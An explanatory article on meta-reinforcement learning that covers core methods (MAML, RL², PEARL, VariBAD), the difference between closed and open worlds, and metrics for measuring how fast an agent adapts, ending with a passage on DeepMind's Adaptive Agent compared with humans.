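# Meta-reinforcement learning in open-world deployment: measuring fast adaptation and assessing reliability beforehand

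## What is meta-reinforcement learning, and what is an open world?

Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program trains on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one from little experience. It builds on reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by acting and seeing how well it did, and tries to make that learning faster. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, pointed out that the best Atari-playing systems of the time needed tens of thousands of attempts per game, or nearly 40 days of nonstop play, while a human player had needed two hours. They attributed most of the gap to the program's lack of prior knowledge, which meta-RL tries to supply through training.

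### Reinforcement learning

In a simple example, a small robot starts in the middle of an empty floor and has to reach an unmarked goal somewhere on a circle of radius one metre around it. At each step the robot is in some *state*, here its position, and chooses an *action*, a short move in some direction. The environment then returns a new state and a number called the *reward*, for example 1 while the robot is on the goal and 0 elsewhere. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, which starts with the robot in the middle and ends after a fixed number of steps.

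The formal name for such an environment is a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the robot got there. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, write an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the probabilities of the starting states, a reward function, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a number of steps $T$. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return in an episode:

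$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over randomness in the environment and in the policy's choices. When $\gamma$ is below 1, an early reward counts more than a late one, so a policy that reaches the goal quickly scores higher.

This works for a single fixed goal, and after enough episodes the policy drives straight to it. But if someone moves the goal, the policy no longer works and training has to start again. Beck and colleagues say training may take hundreds of thousands of interactions for a task of this kind.

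### Two loops and a distribution of tasks

An RL algorithm is a function that takes data from past episodes and returns a policy. People normally write this function by hand. In meta-RL, parts of the function depend on adjustable numbers, $\theta$, which are tuned by machine learning too.

The tuning needs many tasks. A *task* is one MDP, and a *task distribution*, written $p(\mathcal{M})$, is a collection of tasks and their probabilities. For the robot, each goal position is a task, and all positions on the circle are equally likely. In most research, the tasks share states and actions but differ in the reward, the dynamics (how the world responds to an action) or the starting state.

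Learning then runs in two loops. The *inner loop*, called *adaptation*, works within one task. The robot acts and collects data, and the function $f_\theta$ turns the data into a better policy for that task's goal. The *outer loop*, called *meta-training*, works across tasks. It draws a batch of goals, runs the inner loop on each, and adjusts $\theta$ so that the resulting policies earn more reward. Researchers then freeze $\theta$ and run the inner loop on held-out tasks, which is called *meta-testing*. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) explains that a meta-test examines how much meta-training helps with learning a new task, so the agent has to do some learning during the test.

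Beck and colleagues note two drawbacks of meta-training. It uses far more data than ordinary training, and the resulting learner fits the tasks it trained on but may do worse on others. In their example, training a robot chef in many simulated kitchens takes substantial resources, but it happens only once, and the robot then needs only a short adaptation to each customer's kitchen.

### The objective

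In slightly different notation, Beck and colleagues state what the outer loop maximises as

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim p(\mathcal{M})}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}\,|\,f_\theta,M}\left[\,\sum_{k=K}^{H-1}G(\tau_k)\right]$$

- $M$ is one task, drawn from the distribution $p(\mathcal{M})$.
- $\mathcal{D}$ is everything the agent experiences on that task, using the policies that $f_\theta$ produces along the way.
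- $\tau_k$ is episode number $k$ on that task and $G(\tau_k)$ is its discounted return, the sum from the previous formula.
- $H$ is the number of episodes the agent gets on the task.
- $K$ is the number of episodes allowed before scoring starts. Counting begins at zero, so with $K=0$ the very first episode counts, and the last episode is number $H-1$.

$K$ affects how an agent explores. With $K=3$, the robot can drive anywhere for three episodes before scoring begins, whereas with $K=0$ every detour lowers its score. Free episodes therefore favour risky exploration. A long scored period also makes exploration worthwhile, because the agent has more time to use what it finds. Two agents with the same architecture can search in quite different ways if they are meta-trained with different $K$ and $H$. Any claim about how fast an agent adapts should therefore include the *adaptation budget*, the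 number of episodes or actions the agent may spend on a task before scoring.

The robot's state is its position, which carries no information about where the goal is. The goal is a *hidden context*, a property of the task that the agent cannot observe and has to infer. Beck and colleagues therefore treat meta-RL as a partially observable MDP in which the unobserved part of the true state is the identity of the task. The best policy then has to depend on the history of what happened, or on an adequate summary of it. The methods below differ in where they keep that summary.

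### "Trial" and "episode"

Researchers use "episode" and "trial" in opposite ways. Duan and colleagues call one attempt an episode and a series of attempts at the same task a trial. DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team swapped the two terms in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), because research on human behaviour uses "trial" for a single attempt.

| Source | One attempt, from reset to end | All attempts at one task |
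|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | episode | trial |
| Beck and colleagues | episode | trial, or lifetime |
| *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* | trial | episode |

From here on, "episode" always means one attempt, whichever word the original paper used. In the formula above, $H$ is the number of episodes, but in several of the papers below it is the number of steps within an episode.

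### Gradient steps from a learned starting point

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced the method known as MAML. The policy is a neural network, and meta-training produces a set of starting weights $\phi_0$. Faced with a new goal, the robot runs some episodes with those weights, estimates in which direction a small change of the weights would raise its return, and takes a step of size $\alpha$ that way:

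$$\phi_1=\phi_0+\alpha\nabla_{\phi_0}\hat{J}(\mathcal{D}_0,\pi_{\phi_0})$$

Adaptation changes the weights themselves. The robot behaves the same way for every goal until the gradient step, which shifts the policy towards the part of the circle where the robot found reward. The outer loop measures the return after this step and adjusts the starting weights $\phi_0$ to improve it, so $\phi_0$ doesn't have to perform well before the step. Computing the adjustment requires differentiating through the gradient step.

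Finn and colleagues tested this on a point moving in a plane towards goals placed at random in a unit square. They meta-trained for a single update based on 20 episodes, and performance on new goals kept improving when they allowed up to four updates. Their task was easier than the circle in one respect, because the reward was the negative squared distance to the goal and so every step gave some information about where the goal was. With the circle robot's all-or-nothing reward, an episode that misses the goal adds nothing to a plain policy-gradient estimate, so the starting policy would have to vary its attempts enough for a few to reach the goal.

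### Memory with fixed weights

RL², the method of Duan and colleagues, keeps the weights fixed after meta-training. The agent is a recurrent neural network, which carries a vector of activations, the hidden state, from each step to the next. At every step the network receives the new position, the last action, the last reward and a flag that marks the end of an episode, and uses them to update the hidden state. The hidden state persists when the robot goes back to the middle of the floor and resets only when a new task begins.

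When the robot meets a new goal, the network's hidden state changes while its weights stay fixed. With a well-trained network, the robot would drive out to the circle and follow it round, and the hidden state would record in some form the stretch already covered. Once the robot receives a reward, the hidden state changes again, and in the next episode the robot heads straight for the rewarded spot. The network learns to search this way without being programmed to, because the outer loop maximises the total reward over all the episodes on a task ($K=0$), and searching well increases that total. A change of behaviour that comes from memory of recent experience, without any change to the weights, is usually called *in-context adaptation*.

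Duan and colleagues compared RL² with human-designed algorithms for multi-armed bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several slot machines with unknown odds. With 10 machines and 100 pulls, RL² averaged a reward of 83.5, against 82.8 for the Gittins index, a classical method proven optimal for a closely related setting. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, RL² scored lower than the Gittins index, 438.9 to 463.7. The same network matched the Gittins index when the researchers trained it to imitate that method, which shows that the network could represent the better procedure but the outer loop had failed to find it.

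*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* presents the Adaptive Agent (AdA), which works on the same principle with a Transformer as its memory. A Transformer can access many earlier steps directly, whereas a recurrent network has to compress them into one running vector. This mattered a great deal in AdA's simulated 3D world, where the team found that plain recurrent networks could not adapt at all.

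### Explicit inference of the task

The robot can also keep an explicit estimate of where the goal is. *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Rakelly, Zhou et al., 2019) does this with a method called PEARL. One network takes the experience so far as input and outputs a probability distribution over a short vector $z$ that describes the task. A second network, the policy, takes a value of $z$ as an input. On a new task, the weights of both networks stay fixed and the distribution over $z$ changes. At the start of each episode, the agent draws a value of $z$ and acts as though it were correct until the episode ends. It then uses the new experience to narrow the distribution and draws again.

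On the circle, guess-and-check means driving from the centre to a different point in each episode, which works but is inefficient. If the reward appears only within 0.2 metres of the goal, one visit to the circle rules out an arc of about 0.4 metres. The circumference is about 6.3 metres, so covering it would take some sixteen episodes even if no two guesses overlapped. A robot that followed the circle could cover it in one lap, given a long enough episode. Rakelly and colleagues ran nearly this experiment, with goals on a semicircle, 100 for training and 100 for testing. PEARL began to adapt after about five episodes on average, roughly as many as guess-and-check should need on a semicircle of radius 1. They also had to give the agent a more informative reward during meta-training, because learning from the all-or-nothing reward alone was too hard.

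*VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) keeps the idea of a belief about the task, but gives the policy the belief itself, including how uncertain it is, instead of a single draw from it. The agent updates this belief at every step. The policy can then act on a belief such as "somewhere on the two thirds of the circle I have not covered", and can learn to follow the circle. To make the belief informative, meta-training includes another network that predicts the task's states and rewards, including future ones, from the belief. This network is not used at test time.

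The standard of comparison is the *Bayes-optimal* policy, which explores only as much as will increase its expected reward in the time remaining. It can be computed exactly only for very small problems. Zintgraf and colleagues used a small grid with a hidden goal and six episodes of 15 steps. From its second episode on, the Bayes-optimal agent did as well as an agent that already knew the goal. VariBAD did so from the third episode, and posterior sampling, the guess-and-check strategy that PEARL approximates, needed all six.

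Belief-based methods are limited because a belief can cover only the kinds of task that meta-training taught the network to represent. Beck and colleagues note that task inference fails when a new task falls outside that range. Memory-based agents have a similar weakness. MAML is slower, but its inner loop is an ordinary learning algorithm, so it can in principle keep improving on a task unlike any it trained on, as long as it receives some reward. This guarantee is weak, since a single noisy step can make the policy worse, but it starts to matter once the robot leaves the circle.

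### Closed and open worlds

Suppose a robot is meta-trained on floors with many levels of friction, then tested on a floor with a level it has not encountered. Only the value is new, because friction already varied during training. The robot has learned to detect slipping, estimate friction from it and adjust its gait. Several standard tests have this form. One used by Rakelly and colleagues randomises the physical parameters of a simulated walking robot, with 40 settings for training and 10 for testing.

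Now suppose the same robot reaches a sliding door, but every door in its training had a handle that turned. None of the parameters it learned to estimate can represent sliding. The robot has to detect that its model of doors is incomplete before it can start to extend it.

The friction test takes place in a *closed world*, a setting whose possible variations are fixed in advance. The sliding door belongs to an *open world*, where unforeseen kinds of change can occur. Published definitions are similar in substance. *NovelGym* (2024), which presents a software environment for testing such agents, describes a closed world as one where the agent has all the task-relevant concepts beforehand. For machine learning in general, *Information Theory in Open-world Machine Learning Foundations, Frameworks, and Future Direction* (2025) defines the closed-world assumption as all classes and data distributions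 being known and unchanging. *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds* (2026) treats a world as open when its rules, pay-offs or dynamics may change without warning.

Such a change is called a *novelty*. The most commonly used definition comes from SAIL-ON, a research programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. According to *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025), a situation is novel under this definition if it violates a stated or unstated assumption in the agent's model of its environment and the other agents in it. The paper calls this a good definition that covers a very broad space. That seems right, because a change can violate an assumption and still have little effect on the agent's performance.

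An *out-of-distribution task* is one that the training distribution does not cover, but it is not necessarily a novelty. A floor more slippery than any in training is out of distribution, and the robot may fail on it, but the designers foresaw that friction would vary and were wrong only about the range. The sliding door is a novelty because they had not foreseen that kind of variation at all. Whether something is a novelty therefore depends on the agent's preparation as well as on the world, so once the designers add sliding doors to the training tasks, the sliding door is no longer a novelty.

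Variety alone does not make a world open either. AdA trained in XLand 2.0, a simulator with more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks. XLand is closed by the definition used here because a fixed language generates those tasks from goals, layouts and rules for what happens when objects meet, although its developers call the task space open-ended.

Open worlds also break the assumption, built into the mathematics above, that the task stays the same until the agent moves on to another. RL² clears its memory when a new task begins, so somebody has to know when that is. In the NovGrid environments used in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), for example, a yellow key opens a door until the rules change and only the blue key does. The agent isn't told about the change and finds out by failing. PEARL would handle this badly because it pools its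 experience without regard to order, so old evidence that the yellow key works keeps its full weight.

The same questions now come up for language-model agents. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) studies how agents that operate a computer through its command line respond when the software around them changes. These agents were not trained with the two loops described above and are not meta-reinforcement learners in the classical sense. They resemble RL² in that their behaviour can change with the record of what they have just done while their weights stay fixed.

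Capability is how well an agent performs on average after it has used its adaptation budget, which is what the meta-RL objective measures. Reliability is how consistently, robustly, predictably and safely the agent performs. For example, a robot that immediately finds nine goals out of ten but drives into a wall on the tenth is capable but not reliable.

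## How is the speed of adaptation measured?

A meta-test produces one score for each episode an agent spends on a new task. The *adaptation curve* plots these scores against experience. Researchers condense this curve into a single number in several ways, and the choice can change which of two agents ranks as the faster learner.

Suppose two agents each get five episodes on the same new task, where 0 is the worst possible score and 1 the best.

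| Episode | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Agent B | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

A starts well and hardly improves, while B starts badly and finishes ahead. Write $R_k$ for the score in episode $k$, counting from 1, and $H$ for the number of episodes. The common measures then give:

| Measure | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
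| First-episode (zero-shot) score | $R_1$ | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Last-episode score | $R_H$ | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Gain | $R_H-R_1$ | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Episodes needed to reach 0.5 | $\min\{k:R_k\ge 0.5\}$ | 1 | 3 |
| Episodes needed to reach 0.7 | $\min\{k:R_k\ge 0.7\}$ | never | 4 |
| Cumulative score | $\sum_k R_k$ | 2.90 | 2.70 |
| Regret against a perfect agent | $\sum_k (1-R_k)$ | 2.10 | 2.30 |

### The curve and its slope

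Hoppmann and Scholz define adaptation speed as the slope of the curve. They write the agent's loss on a task $T_j$ after $k$ update steps as

$$\mu_{\varphi,T_j}(k)=\mathcal{L}_j\big(\theta_j^{(k)},X_j^{(k)}\big)$$

where $\varphi$ is what the agent learned in meta-training, $\theta_j^{(k)}$ are its parameters for this task after $k$ steps, and $X_j^{(k)}$ is the experience it has collected. In reinforcement learning the loss is usually the return with a minus sign, so a fast learner's loss falls steeply. Nobody knows this function in advance, so researchers estimate it from the scores in successive episodes. B improves by 0.30, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05 from one episode to the next, and A by 0.05, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01. B is therefore faster throughout, even in the first two episodes, when its score is lower. Some of that speed only reflects how much room B had to improve.

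One of two ways to draw the adaptation curve is to use a single session. *EvoTest* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has an agent play the same text adventure game several times in a row. The game resets to an identical start each time, so any lasting improvement has to come from the agent. The agent is a language model with fixed weights, and a second language model rewrites its instructions and memory between episodes. Its curve can be read like that of a classical meta-reinforcement learner, although it isn't one.

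*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* uses separate sessions of 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13 episodes and plots only the last score from each. The agent is told how many episodes it has, and this budget affects how it explores, so its first score in a five-episode session may be lower than its score in a one-episode session. The example above assumes that A and B behave the same way whatever their budget.

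### First score, last score and gain

The first-episode score suits deployments where the agent can't practice first, as when a robot has to carry something fragile on its first day. Research on transfer learning, the study of how training on one task helps with another, calls a related measure *jumpstart*. *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the word for the initial performance itself, but *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) uses it for the improvement over an agent without the earlier training. The second definition is more informative about meta-training, because if an untrained agent also scored 0.45 in its first episode, meta-training would have contributed very little to A's good start. *An Optimization Framework for Task Sequencing in Curriculum Learning* (2019) averages over the first few episodes, which makes the figure less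 dependent on luck.

The last-episode score suits a deployment where performance during practice doesn't matter, for example when a robot can spend a night in an empty kitchen before anyone needs it. But a single episode's score is noisy. *APEX* (2026), which also tests language agents on text games, reports the mean over the final five of 50 episodes. The noise can be large: in the game Detective, a baseline agent with no learning mechanism averaged 70 points with a standard deviation of 54.8. *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports both the score in the last of 50 episodes and the average over all 50.

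Gain shows whether the agent adapted at all, since an agent with a fixed policy has zero gain apart from chance variation. It works better as a diagnostic than as a target, because an agent could raise its gain just by doing worse in the first episode.

### Experience needed to reach a threshold

Some users mainly need to know when they can stop supervising. For them the useful measure is time to threshold, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as the first point at which the score passes a chosen level $\tau$. The comparison depends on the level. At 0.5, A is three times as fast as B. At 0.6 they both need three episodes, and at 0.7 A never reaches the threshold. Researchers should therefore set the level before they see the results, ideally at the score the deployment requires.

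An agent that never reaches the threshold has an infinite time to threshold, which makes any average over tasks unusable, so a paper also has to report how often agents reached it. An agent can also cross the threshold and later fall back below it. Where safety matters, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends including it in the threshold, for example by recording the first time that satisfactory service exceeds 0.85 while the rate of violations stays below 0.01.

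Research on language agents often counts the tasks solved within a given number of attempts. This suits work in which a failed attempt has minor consequences and the agent can tell that it failed. But the count rises with the number of attempts even if the agent learns nothing. For example, an agent with an independent 30% chance of success on each attempt has a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts.

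*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang et al., 2025) compares methods on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. With plain prompting, a language model solved 6.8% of the puzzles on the first attempt and 12.9% within three. With Reflexion, in which the model writes notes on its failures before trying again, it solved 6.4% and 12.1%, so the notes apparently helped no more than plain retrying. The paper's own method trains the model on sequences of three episodes, so that it learns to use failures in early episodes in later ones. This method beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 11 percentage points on Sokoban, 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on a simulated shopping site.

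### Cumulative reward

If the robot works for customers while it learns, every episode counts and the sum of the scores is the natural measure. He and colleagues divide the sum by the highest total possible and call the result the area under the curve:

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{H}R_k}{H\cdot R_{\max}}$$

This gives 0.58 for A and 0.54 for B. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calculates the area by joining neighbouring points with straight lines, which gives the first and last episodes half the weight of the others. A still leads by this formula, but only by 2.335 to 2.25. The "area under the curve" in two papers may therefore refer to different quantities.

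A's lead also depends on stopping after five episodes. If both agents kept repeating their fifth-episode scores, B's total would pass A's during the seventh episode.

A plain sum ignores the order of the scores. B's results in reverse, from 0.80 down to 0.10, also add up to 2.70, though they would describe an agent that gets worse with practice. Lou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-TTL*, therefore weight each episode by its number:

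$$\text{W-AUC}=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{H}k\,R_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{H}k\,R_{\max}}$$

B now leads by about 0.66 to 0.60, and the same results in reverse order would score only 0.42. The weighting also swapped the ranking of two agents in Lou and colleagues' own experiments. On Detective, an agent that kept a record of earlier episodes averaged 102.0 points and one using Reflexion averaged 101.3, but the Reflexion agent had the higher weighted area, 0.288 to 0.268, because more of its points came late. They justify these weights by arguing that experience builds up roughly in proportion to the number of episodes. That is reasonable for comparing learning methods, but a customer harmed as much by a bad first episode as by a bad fifth should prefer the plain sum.

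### Regret

*Regret* is the reward an agent loses by not acting optimally from the start. Mutti and Tamar (2024), in *Test-Time Regret Minimization in Meta Reinforcement Learning*, write it for a task $M_i$ as

$$\mathrm{Regret}_H(M_i)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big(V_i^{*}-V_i(\pi_h)\big)\right]$$

where $V_i^{*}$ is the expected return of the best policy for that task and $V_i(\pi_h)$ is that of the policy the agent uses in episode $h$. On a single task with a fixed number of episodes, regret ranks agents exactly as cumulative reward does. What it adds is a sense of how much the agent could have avoided losing. If the best possible score on the task were 0.65 rather than 1, an agent at 0.63 would have almost nothing left to learn.

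Regret also reflects performance over a longer deployment. If an agent stays at 0.63 on a task where 1 is possible, its regret grows linearly, by 0.37 per episode, whereas the regret of an agent that works out the task and then acts optimally stops growing.

Mutti and Tamar ask how slowly regret can grow when training has gone perfectly and the agent knows every detail of each possible task, but not which one it faces. In the worst case, regret still grows with the square root of the number of episodes, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. It can grow much more slowly, with the logarithm, if every pair of tasks differs noticeably in the outcome of some action that the agent can reach and try. The agent can then test the tasks against each other, rule out the wrong ones and follow the best policy for the one that remains. From 100 to 10,000 episodes, a square root grows tenfold, while a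 logarithm only doubles. But they also prove that under this condition alone, regret must grow at least in proportion to the number of possible tasks, even though the agent knows them all perfectly.

A worst-case regret bound must hold for every task in the set. Bayesian regret is instead an average over the task distribution. The Bayes-optimal policy minimises this average but not necessarily the regret on the worst task, so Bayesian regret can be low even when the agent learns slowly on a rare task.

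In practice, $V_i^{*}$ is usually unknown, so *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) replaces regret in training with a measure of progress. *ACDC* (2026), a study of robotic manipulation, assumes that a success rate of 1 is possible and adds up the shortfall from that rate over training. This sum overstates the avoidable loss when perfect success is impossible.

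*Simple regret* measures only how far the final choice falls short of the best option, so it corresponds to the last-episode score. *Meta-Learning for Simple Regret Minimization* (2022) links simple regret to cumulative regret for bandit problems. If an agent makes its final choice at random, in proportion to how often it tried each option, its expected simple regret equals its expected cumulative regret divided by the number of tries. Low cumulative regret therefore guarantees a good final choice on average. Low simple regret doesn't guarantee low cumulative regret, because an agent may make many poor choices while exploring and still choose well at the end.

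Cumulative reward can be a good measure of adaptation in deployment but a poor training objective. Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, built a bandit problem in which the first machine is always better than average but not the best. Early in training, an agent can't yet make use of a better machine, so exploring lowers its total reward and it learns to stop exploring. RL², trained on cumulative reward, collected 56.1 on this problem. Norman and Clune's method trains one policy to explore and another to use the findings, then chooses how many episodes to give each. It collected a cumulative reward of 127.7, slightly more than the 123.3 of Thompson sampling, a standard bandit algorithm.

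### What counts as experience

The horizontal axis of the curve needs a unit. Hoppmann and Scholz separate *adaptation speed*, which counts update steps however much data each step takes, from *sample efficiency*, which counts data however many steps the agent takes to digest it. They write sample efficiency as

$$\mu_{\varphi,T_j}(S)=\mathcal{L}_j\big(\theta_j^{(S)},X\big),\qquad |X|=S$$

which is the loss after adapting to $S$ observations. The two can differ widely: MAML's single update in the moving-point experiment used 20 episodes. For RL², with its fixed weights, counting gradient steps would tell us nothing. For a robot in someone's kitchen, data is the expensive part, and sample efficiency is the better guide. Update steps matter more if the data already exists and computing power is short.

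For language agents, the amount of text processed also matters. *Evolving Memory, Learning to Meta-Control* (2026) reports success at the first attempt, success within four attempts, and the average number of tokens (pieces of text) per task, including those the system spends on updating its memory. Leaving out the memory updates would make an agent that does most of its processing between episodes look more efficient than it is. In this setting, the agent may already have learned from earlier tasks, so first-attempt success mixes zero-shot ability with adaptation from one task to the next.

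A full adaptation budget would include the runs used to tune an algorithm for the test environment, which are easy to overlook. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested learning algorithms that a language model had written. Several did well on new environments, but the researchers had tuned the learning rate (the size of each update) separately for each environment. They acknowledge that this amounts to some evaluation on the test environment beforehand.

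Meta-training takes far more experience than adaptation, and every measure in the table above leaves it out. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* calls this the *weak transfer* setting, as opposed to *strong transfer*, where the learning curve includes earlier training. Weak transfer is a fair basis for comparison if many deployments share the same meta-training. If meta-training takes a million episodes and saves a thousand on each new task, it takes a thousand tasks to make up for those episodes, so a buyer with only three kitchens would want a strong transfer measure.

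### Generalisation and meta-generalisation

An agent may adapt quickly by memorising its latest experience, or learn quickly only on tasks like those in its training. Hoppmann and Scholz have a measure for each problem. The *generalisation error* compares the loss on fresh data from a task with the loss on the data the agent adapted to:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{test}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}$$

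In reinforcement learning, the fresh data comes from further episodes on the same task, with adaptation switched off. The *meta-generalisation error* then compares this gap on held-out tasks with the gap on the meta-training tasks:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}}^{\text{meta}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}}^{\text{held-out tasks}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}}^{\text{training tasks}}$$

Suppose an agent's average loss on its training tasks is 0.20 on the data it adapted to and 0.25 on fresh episodes, a gap of 0.05. On held-out tasks, the losses are 0.30 and 0.50, a gap of 0.20. The meta-generalisation error is the difference between these gaps, 0.15, which suggests that the way the agent learned to adapt fits its training tasks better than new ones. Hoppmann and Scholz call this *meta-overfitting*.

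Both errors are differences, so they don't measure the level of performance. An agent with a loss of 0.9 on every task has a meta-generalisation error of zero but is useless. Hoppmann and Scholz also sum over tasks, so the comparison requires either equal numbers of training and held-out tasks or averaging instead, as in the example.

### Comparing tasks with different rewards

Adaptation speed is harder to measure across several tasks because their rewards have no common unit. In Lou and colleagues' results, an agent with no learning averaged 122.0 points on the game Detective, 39.8 on Zork 1 and 5.0 on Temple. EvoPrompt, a method that searches for better instructions, averaged 108.3, 45.3 and 5.8. EvoPrompt scored higher on two of the three games, but its overall mean was lower (53.1 versus 55.6) because Detective gives far more points than the other two.

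The usual remedy is to divide by a reference score. Both He et al. and Lou et al. use the highest score a game allows. This assumes that the agent can reach the maximum, which may be false in He et al.'s benchmark, where an agent has only 110 steps per episode. Lou et al. also point out that even after this division, some games are easier to improve on than others and so dominate the average. When they choose between candidate methods, they measure each game's score in standard deviations from that game's past results. This balances the games, but the result no longer measures how well the agent plays.

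*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* compares the agent with a copy that its developers trained further on the test tasks. A score of 1 means the agent does as well after a few episodes as the copy did after long training. The method assumes that the copy gets close to the best possible result, and about equally close on every task. If the copy does badly on a task, any other agent will look good on it and may score above 1.

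Another option is to place the agent on a scale from random behaviour to an expert:

$$\text{normalised score}=\frac{R-R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{expert}}-R_{\text{random}}}$$

*Vintix* (2025), which trains one agent for many robotic and other tasks, lists the scores of random behaviour and an expert for each task. Random behaviour scores 115.7 and the expert 805.5 on door locking, compared with 3 and 558.4 on basketball. The lower reference score can matter as much as the upper one. In *Vintix II* (2026), the expert scores 1.0 on both a unicycle-balancing task and a task in which thrusters push a block, but random behaviour scores 0.4 on the first and −1.0 on the second. On a scale where random behaviour is 0 and the expert is 1, a raw score of 0.4 therefore becomes 0 on the unicycle task and 0.7 on the block task. Comparing tasks on this scale assumes that their experts are equally good,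 and the scale magnifies noise where the expert barely beats random behaviour.

Normalising an agent's scores against human scores assumes that the people had the same information, controls and number of attempts as the agent, and that their everyday knowledge is a fair part of the standard. The Adaptive Agent study found that its human players experienced lag, so it also divided each group's scores by that group's own best. The rescaled curves can show whether people and the agent improve at a similar pace, but not which plays better.

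Hoppmann and Scholz doubt that any rescaling solves the problem. Bringing rewards into the same range doesn't make them equally hard to earn, and two reward functions may represent different aims. They suggest this is why the main meta-RL papers examine reward curves task by task. Their objection seems right for comparisons between unrelated tasks, but an average is easier to defend within a family of tasks where the reward means the same thing each time, such as reaching goals on a circle.

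### What papers report

Hoppmann and Scholz find that many papers use "performance" only for the total result on test tasks, and that speed and sample efficiency often appear only in a graph or table, without a definition. A reader can see that one curve rises faster than another but can't compare that difference with results from other papers. Publishing the scores behind each curve would solve much of this problem, because readers could then calculate the measure that suits their own deployment.

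The Adaptive Agent's developers ranked versions of their agent without choosing a single episode budget. They ranked one version above another only if it was a Pareto improvement, meaning it scored at least as well for every number of allowed episodes and better for some. A and B would tie under this rule, which is fair when the budget is unknown but doesn't help someone who has to choose between them.

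Goldie and colleagues state that there is "no single measure of success" for the methods they compare, which produce new learning algorithms by evolving neural networks, by copying a network into another network or a formula, or by asking a language model for code. They use six criteria:

- the return on the meta-training tasks
- the return on environments outside the training distribution
- the number of samples meta-learning needs
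- the running time of meta-training
- the running time of meta-testing
- how easily a person can understand the resulting algorithm, judged as low, medium or high

No method was best on every measure. For one of the learned components, the language model's algorithms performed worst on the training tasks but best in new environments. Evolved networks needed many samples and were almost impossible to interpret, but they worked best for algorithms that take many inputs.

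This comparison uses returns at the end of training and measures speed on a new task only as running time, so it would not show A's better start. Goldie and colleagues also divide each return by the evolved network's average, which makes a comparison unreliable where that network fails, as one did on a simulated walking robot. They combine results across environments using the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the results before averaging. This keeps a few extreme scores from distorting the average, but it also removes the worst failures. The Adaptive Agent study usually reports the 20th percentile instead. If that is 0.5, the agent scores at least 0.5 on 80% of the tasks.

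## How fast do the best agents adapt compared with people?

By late 2026, the best language-model agents could work out unfamiliar puzzle games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in fewer actions than a typical person, provided the software around them preserved their earlier reasoning. Three years earlier, DeepMind had compared people with AdA, a classical meta-reinforcement learner, and found that both improved over a similar number of minutes.

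### The Adaptive Agent in XLand

In many tasks in AdA's simulator, XLand 2.0, the player has to combine objects to make new ones. The player sees a room of coloured objects in first person and earns reward only while some goal holds, such as being near a purple cube. If there is no purple cube at the start, the player has to make one using the task's *production rules*, each of which consists of a condition and a list of new objects. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come near each other. According to *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, a task can hide a whole rule, one of the objects, or the relation the objects must be in. The player then has to experiment, and a wrong combination can use up an object needed for the right one.

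An episode lasts between 10 and 40 seconds. AdA had one to six episodes per task in meta-training, so the test sessions of 8 and 13 episodes required it to keep adapting for longer than it had in training. Even 13 episodes of the maximum length take less than nine minutes.

This speed depended on extensive preparation. Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to teach an agent anything, so the team compared AdA's score on each new task with that of a policy that does nothing, and discarded the task if the comparison suggested AdA had little to learn from it. A second method kept an archive of the tasks on which AdA still seemed to be losing the most reward in its last episode. For the first four billion steps, AdA also learned to imitate a smaller agent the team had already trained.

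The team tested AdA on 1,000 held-out tasks and 30 hand-written ones. With more episodes, AdA's score improved on over 80% of the tasks. This is good evidence that AdA can adapt to new rules, but those rules applied in a world it already knew thoroughly.

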